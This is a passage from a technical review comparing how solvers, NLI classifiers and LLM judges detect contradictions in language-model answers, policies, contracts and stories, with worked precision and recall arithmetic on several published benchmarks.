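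The reference translations have errors too. FOLIO, a standard collection, contains about 500 short stories that experts translated into logic and checked with a theorem prover. In a separate study, Brunello's group re-examined part of it and found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas, enough to distort the scores of the models tested on it.

### How translation errors add up

Even a small error rate per statement can make a checker miss many contradictions, because every statement involved must be translated correctly. If we treat the 93 percent from the case-file study as the chance that a program translates one statement correctly, and assume errors are independent, all three statements of the merger contradiction come through correctly with probability 0.93³, or about 80 percent. Translation errors alone would then make the checker miss about a fifth of three-statement contradictions.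 The probability of translating every statement correctly falls to 75 percent for the four statements about the review committee and 48 percent for a ring of ten events.

Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic here, though only slightly for short conflicts. If each statement has a 7 percent chance of error, the chance that all three are right ranges from 79 percent, if errors never coincide, to 93 percent, if they always do. For the ring of ten, the range is 30 to 93 percent. Some errors are also harmless. If a translator writes "no later than" for one "before" in a cycle, the other strict arrows still produce the contradiction.

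However, grading statements one at a time will not reveal a cycle that breaks because two individually correct formulas use different symbols for the same event. The 80 percent figure therefore relies on the assumption that the translator also uses the same symbol for the same event across sentences.

Mistranslations also create false contradictions, even when the solver is sound, and longer answers are more likely to contain one. An answer with 40 statements would contain about three mistranslated ones on average. How many of these clash with the rest of the answer depends on the text. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten does. Then about 24 percent of consistent answers would trigger an alarm. If one answer in ten contains a three-statement contradiction, a thousand answers would produce about 85 justified alarms and 220 false ones, a precision of 28 percent. With five statements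 per answer and everything else unchanged, the false-alarm rate would be about 3.5 percent and precision about 72 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to the case-file study. If 7 percent of commitments are wrong, about 30 percent of sets with five commitments contain at least one error. Some of the contradictions in the starting figure of 0.56 could therefore come from the extractor, and a repair that removes them improves the score without improving the answers.

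The most common way to reduce translation errors is to run each formula through a syntax checker and return the error message to the model. This makes formulas readable to the solver but does little to check their meaning. Other researchers produce several translations and compare them. Brunello and colleagues describe a method by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett that turns the formula back into ordinary language and uses a solver to test whether the round trip preserved the formula.

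Some systems treat an unsatisfiable set of formulas as a sign of mistranslation and revise the formulas in the unsat core. That makes sense for a technical specification that people believe to be consistent. But a language model's answer may itself be contradictory, and a translator told to revise until the formulas are satisfiable could remove the contradiction the checker was meant to report. It is safer to have a person or a separate model compare the sentences in the core with their formulas, which for the merger answer means reading three sentences. This filters out false alarms with little effort, but it doesn't help with contradictions lost in translation, because the solver returns no core for those.

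## How learned verifiers judge contradiction, and how they score on benchmarks

A learned verifier uses a trained model to check text in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate it into formulas. It can assess almost any passage, including vague sentences that a symbolic checker would skip. But its verdict is an estimate without a solver's guarantee, and only testing can show how often it is right.

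### Scoring a pair of sentences

The simplest learned verifiers are classifiers for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling how one short text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if someone who reads the premise would infer the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither applies. The classifier works in four steps:

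1. A program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one input, with a separator between them.
2. A neural network, trained on a large collection of pairs that people have labelled, reads the two together and returns a number for each label.
3. The softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total.
4. The program flags the pair if the probability of contradiction is above a threshold.

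Suppose the premise is "The audit ended in March", the hypothesis is "The auditors were still interviewing staff in May", and the network returns scores of 3 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −1 for entailment. Raising e to each score gives about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 percent. The program flags the pair if the threshold is 50 percent but not if it is 90 percent. A lower threshold catches more contradictions but raises more false alarms. Swapping the two texts can change the score, even though two texts that contradict each other do so in either order, so some programs score both orders.

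The labels behind these classifiers use a looser definition of contradiction than a solver does. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) uses the field's conventional definition, under which two sentences contradict each other when they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" look contradictory, but both can be true if she buys it for her colleagues. People also disagree about such cases. In a collection where 100 annotators labelled every pair, "contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs, but on average only 62 percent of the annotators chose it for those pairs, and they were never unanimous.

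Chan and colleagues tested general language models prompted to give an NLI label. On pairs for which at least 80 percent of annotators chose the same label, Gemma-4-31B picked that label 94.5 percent of the time and the three GPT-5.6 models 91.7 to 93.1 percent. These figures cover all three labels, so they don't show what share of reported contradictions are real. On the 275 disputed pairs, Gemma-4-31B answered "contradiction" for 195, or 71 percent.

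Small classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Brackin notes in *Privacy Washing* (2026) that classifiers trained on the standard collections exceed 90 percent accuracy on general text, but one of them, a version of DeBERTa-large, scored only 66.3 percent on statute law questions in a 2023 competition.

### Comparing an answer with other answers to the same question

An NLI classifier can also compare an answer with further answers that the model gives to the same question. If the model is guessing, the answers will tend to disagree. Let the original answer have sentences 1 to k, let the model produce N further answers, and let p(i, n) be the probability that sentence i contradicts further answer n:

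- Score of sentence i = [p(i, 1) + p(i, 2) + … + p(i, N)] / N
- Score of the whole answer = the highest sentence score

Suppose an answer has three sentences, and the model produces five more answers. The sentence dating the resignation to March gets contradiction probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.70. The other two sentences average 0.05 and 0.10. The answer's score is the highest of these averages, 0.70. Averaging over the sentences instead would give 0.28, and the one doubtful sentence would count for less in a longer answer.

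This score measures disagreement between answers, so it can miss a contradiction within a single answer. If the model makes the same three incompatible statements about the merger every time, each sentence matches the other answers and the score stays near zero. An answer that contains no contradiction can also get a high score if the other answers give different dates.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, looks for hallucinations (fluent but false statements) by comparing a model's answer with further answers to the same question. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested its natural language inference (NLI) version with five further answers per question. The paper reports the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a correct one; guessing would give 50 percent. On question answering, the figure was 73.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B's answers, 69.8 percent for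 Llama-3.2-3B's, and about 63 percent for Qwen3-8B's and Qwen3-14B's. Across all types of task, it ranged from 50.5 to 81.0 percent. GPT-4o-mini decided which answers were wrong, and the test did not measure whether any answer contradicted itself.

### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is faulty. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o two sentences at a time and asked whether they made opposing claims about the same subject, whether both could be true in the same context, and whether they merely concerned different aspects of a topic. The model returned a verdict, a short reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

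A judge can also read all the documents in one prompt. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) asked models to answer yes or no on whether a set of documents contained conflicting information. Claude 3 Sonnet, reasoning step by step, had 95 percent precision (the share of flagged sets that did contain a conflict) but only 57 percent recall (the share of sets with a conflict that it flagged). Llama-3.3-70B, answering directly, had 92 percent precision and 54 percent recall. The precision figures are inflated because 62.5 percent of the sets contained a conflict, so a judge that always said yes would have had 62.5 percent precision.

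In *CLASH*, As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they asked Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Maverick to list every self-contradiction in a whole policy document. The models found over 90 percent of the contradictions, but under 14 percent of the items they listed were correct. The form of the question probably explains much of the difference, because a model answering yes or no can raise only one false alarm per set of documents, while a model writing a list can raise any number.

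Many recent systems therefore use two passes. The first proposes candidate conflicts and has to be permissive, because the second never examines a conflict that the first drops. The second examines each candidate closely and rejects the false ones. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a similar division of labour on the Model Spec, OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs, and grouped related rules of equal authority into 32 batches. The judge could report a conflict only if it described a situation in which both rules apply, explained why no response could satisfy both, and showed that the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict.

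The system made 13 reports, and the researchers confirmed five of them by hand. One rule is that the model shouldn't change parts of a user's text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code meant for use should run. If a user submits code with a syntax error and asks only for comments to be added, the model can't follow both. The precision of 5 in 13 was the highest of the six methods the researchers compared. It is lower than the benchmark figures below, but the test used a real document with no planted conflicts. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so recall can't be calculated.

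### The cost of checking pairs

A text with 50 statements contains 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Suppose exactly one pair is contradictory, and the judge flags 90 percent of contradictory pairs and 2 percent of consistent ones. On average it will raise 0.9 correct flags and 24.5 false ones, so about 1 flag in 28 is right. The judge is correct on 98 percent of the pairs, but a person has to read about 25 flags for a 90 percent chance of finding the contradiction. For half the flags to be right, the judge would have to flag only about 0.07 percent of consistent pairs, or one in 1,360.

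A permissive first pass improves these odds. If it discards 95 percent of the consistent pairs and 5 percent of the contradictory ones, the same judge raises about 1.2 false flags and 0.86 correct ones, so 41 percent of its flags are correct. This estimate is optimistic, because the consistent pairs that survive most resemble contradictions, and the judge will probably misjudge more than 2 percent of them.

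The first pass can also discard much more than 5 percent of the real conflicts. Brackin searched the privacy policies of 123 companies for promises that a later passage undermines, using an NLI classifier to screen pairs of statements and three language models to vote on the remaining pairs. A rerun found at least one undermined promise in 13.0 percent of the policies with a filter that dropped pairs too dissimilar in meaning, and in 20.3 percent without it.

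Brackin did not compare these votes with expert judgements and states that their precision is unknown. The prompt also covered more than strict contradiction. "We do not sell your personal information" and "we disclose identifiers to advertising partners" can both be true, although the second undermines the impression the first gives. A judge that flags such pairs may be useful to a regulator, but a solver would correctly classify them as consistent.

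### Conflicts that no pair contains

Even a verifier that judged every pair of statements correctly would miss the contradiction in the merger answer. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that arbitrarily large sets of statements can contain a contradiction that checking pairs won't detect. The proof generalizes the example of four meetings on three days by requiring N things to have different labels when only N − 1 labels exist.

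Checking larger groups soon becomes impractical. Fifty statements make 19,600 groups of three and 230,300 groups of four. An NLI classifier can take several sentences as its premise, and if two of the merger statements form the premise, the third plainly contradicts them. But something has to choose those two statements first. A judge that reads the whole text doesn't need this step, but it has to work out which statements matter and link them correctly.

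Gokul and colleagues tried to test three-part contradictions with sets of three documents. In their example, the Smiths always holiday in the tropics in winter, they enjoy skiing every winter, and they take only one holiday a year, in winter. The models detected these conflicts less often than conflicts between two documents. However, the annotators saw a conflict in only 17 of 40 such sets, compared with 84 of 100 examples involving one or two documents. Some of the sets may not be contradictory, since the Smiths, for example, could ski near home at weekends. The models' lower scores are therefore weak evidence about how well they handle real three-part contradictions.

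### Results on legal and policy documents

Mantravadi and colleagues had a language model write 50 legal documents for a fictional aerospace company and insert contradictions into them. They then compared an NLI classifier (BART-large), GPT-4o as a judge, and a combination of the two:

| Verifier | Precision within a document | Recall within a document | Precision across documents | Recall across documents |
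|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 37.3% | 81.6% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 76.3% | 31.9% | 88.2% |
| Combination | 89.5% | 89.5% | 66.1% | 76.5% |

The reported percentages imply that 38 of the 100 pairs within documents were contradictory, and that the classifier flagged 83 pairs, 31 of them correctly. Its precision was therefore 37 percent, and flagging every pair would have given 38 percent, so its verdicts carried almost no information about these pairs. The sample was hard, though, because the researchers included only the planted contradictions and pairs that at least one verifier had flagged, which left out most of the easy consistent pairs. This selection also inflates recall, because it excludes accidental contradictions that every verifier missed.

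The combination weights each model's verdict by its confidence. If the models agree, their shared verdict stands. If they disagree, the more confident model's verdict is used. For example, if the classifier labels a pair contradictory with confidence 0.75 and GPT-4o labels it compatible with confidence 0.90, the score is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.45, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the pair passes. The combination raised 4 false alarms within documents, compared with GPT-4o's 10, and found 34 of the 38 contradictions, more than either model alone. It still missed some obvious contradictions. In one pair that it labelled compatible, the first sentence said that all joint projects started after 10 April 2024 would strictly follow a framework, and the second said that all such projects were exempt from it.

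As Sami and colleagues worked with real documents and a two-stage system. On a local government's personnel policies, which contain 1,755 clauses and about 1.5 million pairs, it proceeds as follows:

1. A language model adds a sentence to each clause saying what it covers and to whom it applies.
2. For each clause, the model writes an imaginary clause that would contradict it. The program then retrieves the 25 real clauses closest to the original and the imaginary one, which leaves about 31,000 pairs.
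3. GPT-5 mini screens these pairs and keeps 490, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.
4. A stronger model rereads each remaining pair together with the five clauses before and after each member.

The table compares the best model in the final step with DeBERTa-v3-base, an NLI classifier. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high.

| Documents | Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
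|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government policies | NLI classifier | 60.2% | 62.0% | 0.611 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 93.8% | 76.0% | 0.840 |
| University regulations | NLI classifier | 33.9% | 76.0% | 0.469 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 86.0% | 0.869 |
| Confidentiality agreements | NLI classifier | 24.2% | 51.8% | 0.330 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 92.8% | 91.4% | 0.921 |

The abstract gives 0.340 as the highest score for NLI and whole-document prompting, which doesn't match the 0.611 in the results. On the two sets of personnel rules, the classifier was given only the pairs that passed the screening, so it would probably have scored lower without it. The choice of language model also matters a good deal, as Llama-4-Maverick scored only 0.607 on the university regulations.

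The NLI classifier almost always missed temporal contradictions, which in this study are incompatible deadlines, durations and effective dates. The category doesn't include impossible orders of events, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a timeline. Sami and colleagues attribute the failures to judging sentences in isolation. A rule and its exception are often next to each other, and someone who reads only the rule will think it conflicts with a clause elsewhere. Given only the two clauses being compared, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 planted contradictions and 29 false ones in the local government policies. Given the neighbouring clauses as well, it confirmed 76 planted contradictions and 5 false ones. Phi-4, a smaller model, confirmed every candidate when given the two clauses alone.

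The precision figures are somewhat inflated because the scoring ignores any flag that pairs a planted clause with the wrong clause. Of the 490 candidates from the local government policies, 184 were such pairs, and a user would have to read any that the judge confirmed.

In the local government policies, the language models found 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions within a document but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. Mantravadi and colleagues also found that conflicts between documents were harder to detect. Gokul and colleagues found the reverse. In their test, Llama-3.3-70B detected 89 percent of conflicts between two documents, while no model detected more than 46 percent of those within one. Their judge read a whole set of documents at once, while the judges in the other two tests received selected pairs, so which kind of conflict is harder to detect seems to depend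 on how the text is presented.

None of these texts is a language model's ordinary answer to a question. Mantravadi and colleagues used only synthetic documents. The personnel rules in As Sami and colleagues' study are real, but the researchers wrote the conflicting clauses themselves. Their contract labels come from human annotators who compared real agreements with a fixed list of hypotheses. Planted conflicts usually reverse a single statement, which suits a verifier that compares two statements at a time. The system also found five conflicts that were already in real documents. For example, one university regulation denies employees without permanent status any right to contest a dismissal, while another lets them file a grievance if a regulation is wrongly applied.

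Another recent test, *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), reports 95.1 percent precision and 78.7 percent recall for an LLM judge on 617 pairs of passages from PDF documents. The judge mostly missed pairs that were identical except for one name or number. It mentioned the difference in its explanations but treated it as immaterial. A program that had extracted the two values could have compared them directly. The study also hid a contradictory claim among five consistent ones. Recall fell only from 85.3 percent for a claim on its own to 84.3 percent, but precision fell from 92.1 to 81.9 percent because longer passages gave the judge more opportunities for false alarms.

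### Results on long stories

Stories are closer to the merger example because they contain many events and the conflicting statements can be far apart. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used o4-mini as a judge to find inconsistencies. The judge extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and quotes both sides of each conflict it reports. The most common errors were in factual detail and in timeline or plot. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, the judge reported 0.52 errors per 10,000 words, of which 0.22 concerned factual details and 0.13 timeline or plot. The timeline category also includes abandoned subplots and effects without causes, so not all of these are impossible timelines. Where a story contradicted an earlier date or season, the two passages were separated by an average of 30 percent of the story's length.

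To validate the judge, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 of each kind. The judge, o4-mini, raised 622 flags, and 550 of them matched a planted error, for a precision of 88.4 percent and a recall of 55.0 percent. On timeline and plot errors, its precision was 81.6 percent and its recall 60.0 percent. Two professional web-novel writers did the same task with an average recall of 13.9 percent and a precision of 66.0 percent, though the paper elsewhere reports their recall as 17.1 percent.

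The comparison with people only weakly supports the judge. The writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, which suggests they read quickly. Both the writers and the judge were scored against the planted errors, so nobody checked whether people agreed with the judge's reports on ordinary stories.

The judge's precision is also likely to be lower on such stories, because they contain far fewer errors than the five per story in the test. In the test, it raised 72 flags that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, though some of these may be real errors. It reported 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the same rate of false alarms would explain nearly all of them. The false alarm rate must vary, since the judge reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5, but we can't tell from the validation how many of the reported errors are real.

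Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, checked their material more carefully. They had language models pick a fact from the opening of an old tale, rewrite the tale as if that fact were false, and join the original opening to the rewritten remainder. At least three people then read each result, and the researchers kept it only if a majority agreed it contained a real continuity error. This left 207 flawed stories, which they mixed with 207 unedited ones. The stories averaged 731 words.

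On this balanced set, where guessing gives 50 percent, the verifiers had the following accuracy:

| Verifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| NLI classifier on all sentence pairs (DeBERTa-v3-large) | 53% |
| o3-mini, depending on reasoning effort | 55–63% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% |
| o1, depending on reasoning effort | 69–71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% |
| English students, on a sample of 50 stories | 76% |

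The students had higher precision and lower recall than the best models. Their mistakes were mostly overlooked details, whereas the models reported errors that weren't there. The models flagged a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as an inconsistency, miscounted survivors, or misjudged how much time had passed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second call to check its findings, was 74 percent accurate. In a separate experiment, the same combination reported errors in 14 percent of the 207 unedited stories. If those stories contain no errors and the two runs are comparable, these figures imply a recall of about 62 percent and a precision of about 82 percent. The precision estimate assumes that half the stories are flawed; if one in ten were, it would fall to about 33 percent.

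Accuracy dropped on longer stories. On 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, o1 did best with 61 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56 percent and the NLI classifier to 48 percent. When the models also had to locate the error, o1 scored 53 percent, compared with 51 percent for a program that always answered "no error". These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The GPT-5.6 models scored 92 to 93 percent on short pairs, but they only had to compare two sentences already paired for them, so those scores are no substitute for a new test on longer stories.

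## Controlled comparisons of the two kinds on the same text

The error rates given so far come from different texts, so a verifier may have scored better because its texts were easier. A fair comparison gives a solver and a learned verifier the same items and marks both against the same labels. Two experiments do this on documents full of rules. One tests a commercial service that decides whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's policy. The other tests how well verifiers judge whether contract clauses support or contradict statements about the contract.

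### How Amazon's service checks an answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks to companies whose chatbots answer questions about refunds, benefits and similar rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. Before any question arrives, the service turns the policy into logic:

1. A program splits the policy into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. For a park's admission policy, one variable records whether it is low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75 percent of the regular fee.
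2. If the model writes something the solver can't read, the program returns the error for repair.
3. The program merges variables with similar descriptions, so that rules from different passages refer to the same things.
4. People may then inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them. This step is optional.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has one premise, about money, and the conclusion that entry is allowed. The solver then compares the translations. By default, the service goes on only with a premise and conclusion that all three translations support. This redundancy guards against a slip by one translator, though not against a mistake that all three make. Finally, the solver tests the result against the policy and returns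 a finding:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the premises |
| Invalid | The policy and the premises rule the conclusion out |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translation | The policy's variables can't express the text |
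| Too complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit |

In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough to visit the park in low season. Paying entirely in cash would cost $35.75, because the 40 percent senior discount lowers the $37.50 fee to $22.50, and a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax are then added. But the park also sells credits worth a dollar each for 60 cents. Using them cuts the discount to 25 percent, which raises the price before tax to $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of that with credits costing $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, which brings the total with tax to $35.34.

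Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer. Both considered the credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without calculating the total. The solver returned "satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and another in which they don't.

### Approving good answers and stopping bad ones

An and colleagues built their test from 391 questions about 59 policy documents. They kept the human-written answers to 377 of these as correct answers; the other 14 questions had no answer in the documents. They then altered correct answers to make bad ones. Of the altered answers, 112 conflict with the policy (for example, "yes" became "no"), 56 lack a necessary condition, and 4 combine a "yes" and a "no" under the same conditions. Including the 14 unanswerable questions, the test has 563 items, 186 of them bad. Every verifier judged each item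 three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatically translated policies.

| Verifier | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Solver, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| LLM judge, three votes must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| LLM judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, span by span | 15.2% | 70.6% |
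| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 86.3% |

FACTS Grounding is a published set of prompts for judging whether a document supports an answer. Both FACTS Grounding and the reasoning judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so current judges may well do better, and so may current translators.

The researchers' main measure is soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Their target was 99 percent. The solver with three translations reached 99.4 percent and the reasoning judge 97.1 percent. As the researchers acknowledge, a verifier can score higher by withholding approval, and one that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Soundness also depends on the share of answers that are bad. A third were bad in this test, but if only one in ten were, the reasoning judge would score about 99.1 percent and also meet the target.

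To see how much of the solver's advantage comes from approving fewer answers, suppose we discard 73 percent of the reasoning judge's approvals at random. The judge would then approve 14.9 percent of good answers, the same as the solver, and 2.4 percent of bad ones. That is about 13 wrong approvals, compared with the solver's 10, and a soundness of 99.2 percent. Because each item appears three times, the solver's 10 wrong approvals may come from as few as four different answers, so the difference of three is weak evidence that the solver is better.

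Redundant translation mostly has the same effect. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169, a loss of nearly nine correct approvals for each wrong one avoided.

The prompt accounts for some of the judge's caution. It required the judge to pick one of the service's own seven findings, which included "translation ambiguous" and "too complex". Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 35.4 percent of good answers under this prompt and 70.6 percent under the FACTS Grounding prompt, though it also approved more bad answers with the latter. The researchers also tested the three-vote judge on slightly fewer items with the extracted logical rules in place of the policy document. This made the judge stricter even though no solver was involved. Its approvals fell from 5.0 to 3.5 percent for bad answers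 and from 29.0 to 24.7 percent for good ones.

All but one of the researchers list an affiliation with AWS, which sells the service, and their altered test set is not public. AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). In this test, the service detected 14.9 percent of correct responses and its overall accuracy was 42.4 percent; only its soundness was near 99 percent.

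### The same results for someone who wants to find faults

An operator who lets only approved answers through cares most about wrong approvals, but someone looking for faults has to read the unapproved answers and needs to know what share of them are bad. In the published counts, the solver with three translations withheld approval from 548 bad answers and 962 good ones, so 36.3 percent of the 1,510 unapproved answers were bad. If it had withheld approval from every answer, the share would have been 33.0 percent.

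| Verifier | Bad answers withheld | Share of withheld answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding everything | 100% | 33.0% |
| Solver, three translations must agree | 98.2% | 36.3% |
| Solver, one translation | 95.2% | 39.5% |
| LLM judge, three votes must agree | 94.6% | 40.8% |
| LLM judge with extended reasoning | 91.2% | 50.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, span by span | 84.8% | 58.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 78.9% | 73.9% |

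With 1,000 answers in these proportions, a reviewer using the solver would read 894 answers to find 324 of the 330 bad ones. With SelfCheckGPT, the reviewer would read about 352 and find 260. SelfCheckGPT is the better fault detector here for most purposes, although it ranks last at avoiding wrong approvals.

But its result probably overstates how well it would detect a chatbot's own errors. In this version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three further answers to each question, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer under test agreed with them. The researchers made the bad answers by altering human ones, often by swapping "yes" and "no", and such changes are easy to detect by comparison with a new answer from a competent model. If a chatbot misreads the policy, its further answers may repeat the misreading and so agree with the wrong answer. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanical alterations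 may not resemble the errors that language models make.

### Why "not approved" doesn't mean "contradicted"

The solver does poorly as a fault detector because every finding except "valid" counts as an alarm. Only "invalid" and "impossible" indicate a conflict. "Satisfiable" means that the answer leaves something undetermined, and the remaining findings mean that the service couldn't translate the text reliably or at all. A person looking for contradictions would act only on the conflicts, and would probably get far fewer false alarms.

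We don't know how many fewer, because An and colleagues do not break the accuracy results down by finding. We can't tell how many of the 112 answers that conflict with the policy were labeled "invalid", or how many correct answers were. They do report by finding how often a language model could revise an answer until the service labeled it valid, but this measures how easily a model can change an answer, not whether the original finding was right. The model succeeded within five rounds for 83.3 percent of "invalid" answers, 68.8 percent of "satisfiable" ones and none of the "impossible" ones.

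Acting only on conflicts would also miss some plainly wrong answers. In the park example, the chatbot wrongly said that $35.40 is not enough, when there is a way to pay. The solver still returned "satisfiable" because the formulas don't specify the number of credits, and the visitor gets in only with the right number.

Most of the conflicts in the test items are between an answer and a policy. Only the four items that combine "yes" and "no" contain an answer that contradicts itself, and four is too few to compare verifiers on this kind of inconsistency.

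### Revising answers and vetting policies

The solver did better when a language model revised rejected answers. An and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrite each answer using the verifier's feedback until the verifier approved it or ten rounds had passed. The share of approved answers rose from 10.5 to 23.6 percent with the solver, from 23.8 to 77.6 percent with the three-vote judge, and from 38.7 to 100 percent with FACTS Grounding. Some of these approvals were unreliable, because 14 of the questions had no answer in the documents. The solver approved a final answer to one of these questions, the three-vote judge to nine, and FACTS Grounding to all 14. The solver has a natural advantage on such questions, because a policy that doesn't cover a subject may provide no variables for translating an answer about it.

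Correcting the translated policy also helped. The researchers tested the service on the airline Ryanair's refund policy with 62 items, 18 of them bad. After people vetted the rules, the service approved 20 of the 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of the bad ones, down from 2. The share of withheld answers that were bad rose from 33 to 43 percent. Vetting took several hours. It used about two-thirds of the items, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

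One correction fixed a contradiction that the automatic translation of the policy had introduced. The Ryanair document first denies refunds to customers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The translation turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so for a customer denied boarding, one rule required a refund and the other prohibited it. The service answered "impossible" to a correct statement that the customer was eligible. It also returned the two clashing rules, which made the fault easy to find.

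People vetting a policy must also look for missing variables, which can let wrong claims pass. As AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains, a claim that homework may be late because of a fake doctor's note might pass if no variable records whether a note is fake.

### Contract clauses with and without a solver

The contract experiment reports contradictions as a separate verdict, so it can answer a question that the AWS test leaves open. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, took clauses from real confidentiality agreements and paired each with a statement about the agreement. The task was to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They ran five language models in several ways, including these:

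- **Plain prompt.** The model reads the clause, the statement and the annotators' guidelines, and picks a label.
- **Solver.** The model translates the clause and the statement into formulas and code for Z3. The label is "contradiction" if the two can't both be true, "entailment" if the clause can't be true while the statement is false, and "neutral" otherwise.

When the code failed, the researchers returned it to the model with the error message up to three times. If it still failed, they counted the pair as an error. In the table, a false contradiction is a neutral pair labelled contradictory, and a missed contradiction is a contradictory pair labelled neutral. Both are percentages of all pairs.

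| Model | False contradictions, plain | False contradictions, Z3 | Missed contradictions, plain | Missed contradictions, Z3 | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 63.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.8% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 65.1% | 48.3% |
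| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 55.9% | 42.1% |

Every model reported fewer false contradictions with the solver but missed more real ones. Entailments labelled as contradictions, and the reverse, were rarer and don't change this pattern.

These percentages look small because most pairs aren't contradictory. If 15 percent are, GPT-OSS-120B with the plain prompt would find about 90 percent of the contradictions (recall), and about 61 percent of its reports would be right (precision). With Z3, it would find about 45 percent, and about 93 percent of its reports would be right. Using Z3 would raise Claude's precision from about 52 to 95 percent and lower its recall only from about 95 to 87 percent. Claude's code always ran after repair, whereas GPT-OSS-120B's failed for 6.1 percent of pairs, DeepSeek's for 23.6 percent and Llama's for 28.7 percent.

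Overall accuracy fell with the solver for four of the five models, but much of that loss had little to do with contradictions. Apart from failed code, the largest source of error for most of the models was entailments mislabeled as neutral. For GPT-OSS-120B, these errors rose from 6.5 to 18.1 percent of pairs. They matter to someone who wants confirmation that a contract supports an answer, but not to someone checking only whether the answer contradicts the contract.

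The paper's error and accuracy figures for Claude with Z3 are inconsistent. The listed errors add up to 12.0 percent of pairs, but the reported accuracy of 74.5 percent implies an error rate of 25.5 percent. If the list were complete, accuracy would be 88 percent, the best result in the study. Claude may instead have missed more contradictions than the table shows.

The size of the sample is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe relabelling 400 examples, give label totals that add up to 500, and report 610 after adding edited versions. They say the most common label makes up 48 percent of the sample, yet they also report that Llama-3.1-8B, under a more elaborate prompt, mislabelled neutral pairs making up 55 percent of it. They may therefore not have run every method on the same pairs. The change is in the same direction for all five models, so its direction is more trustworthy than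 any single figure.

### Strict and ordinary readings

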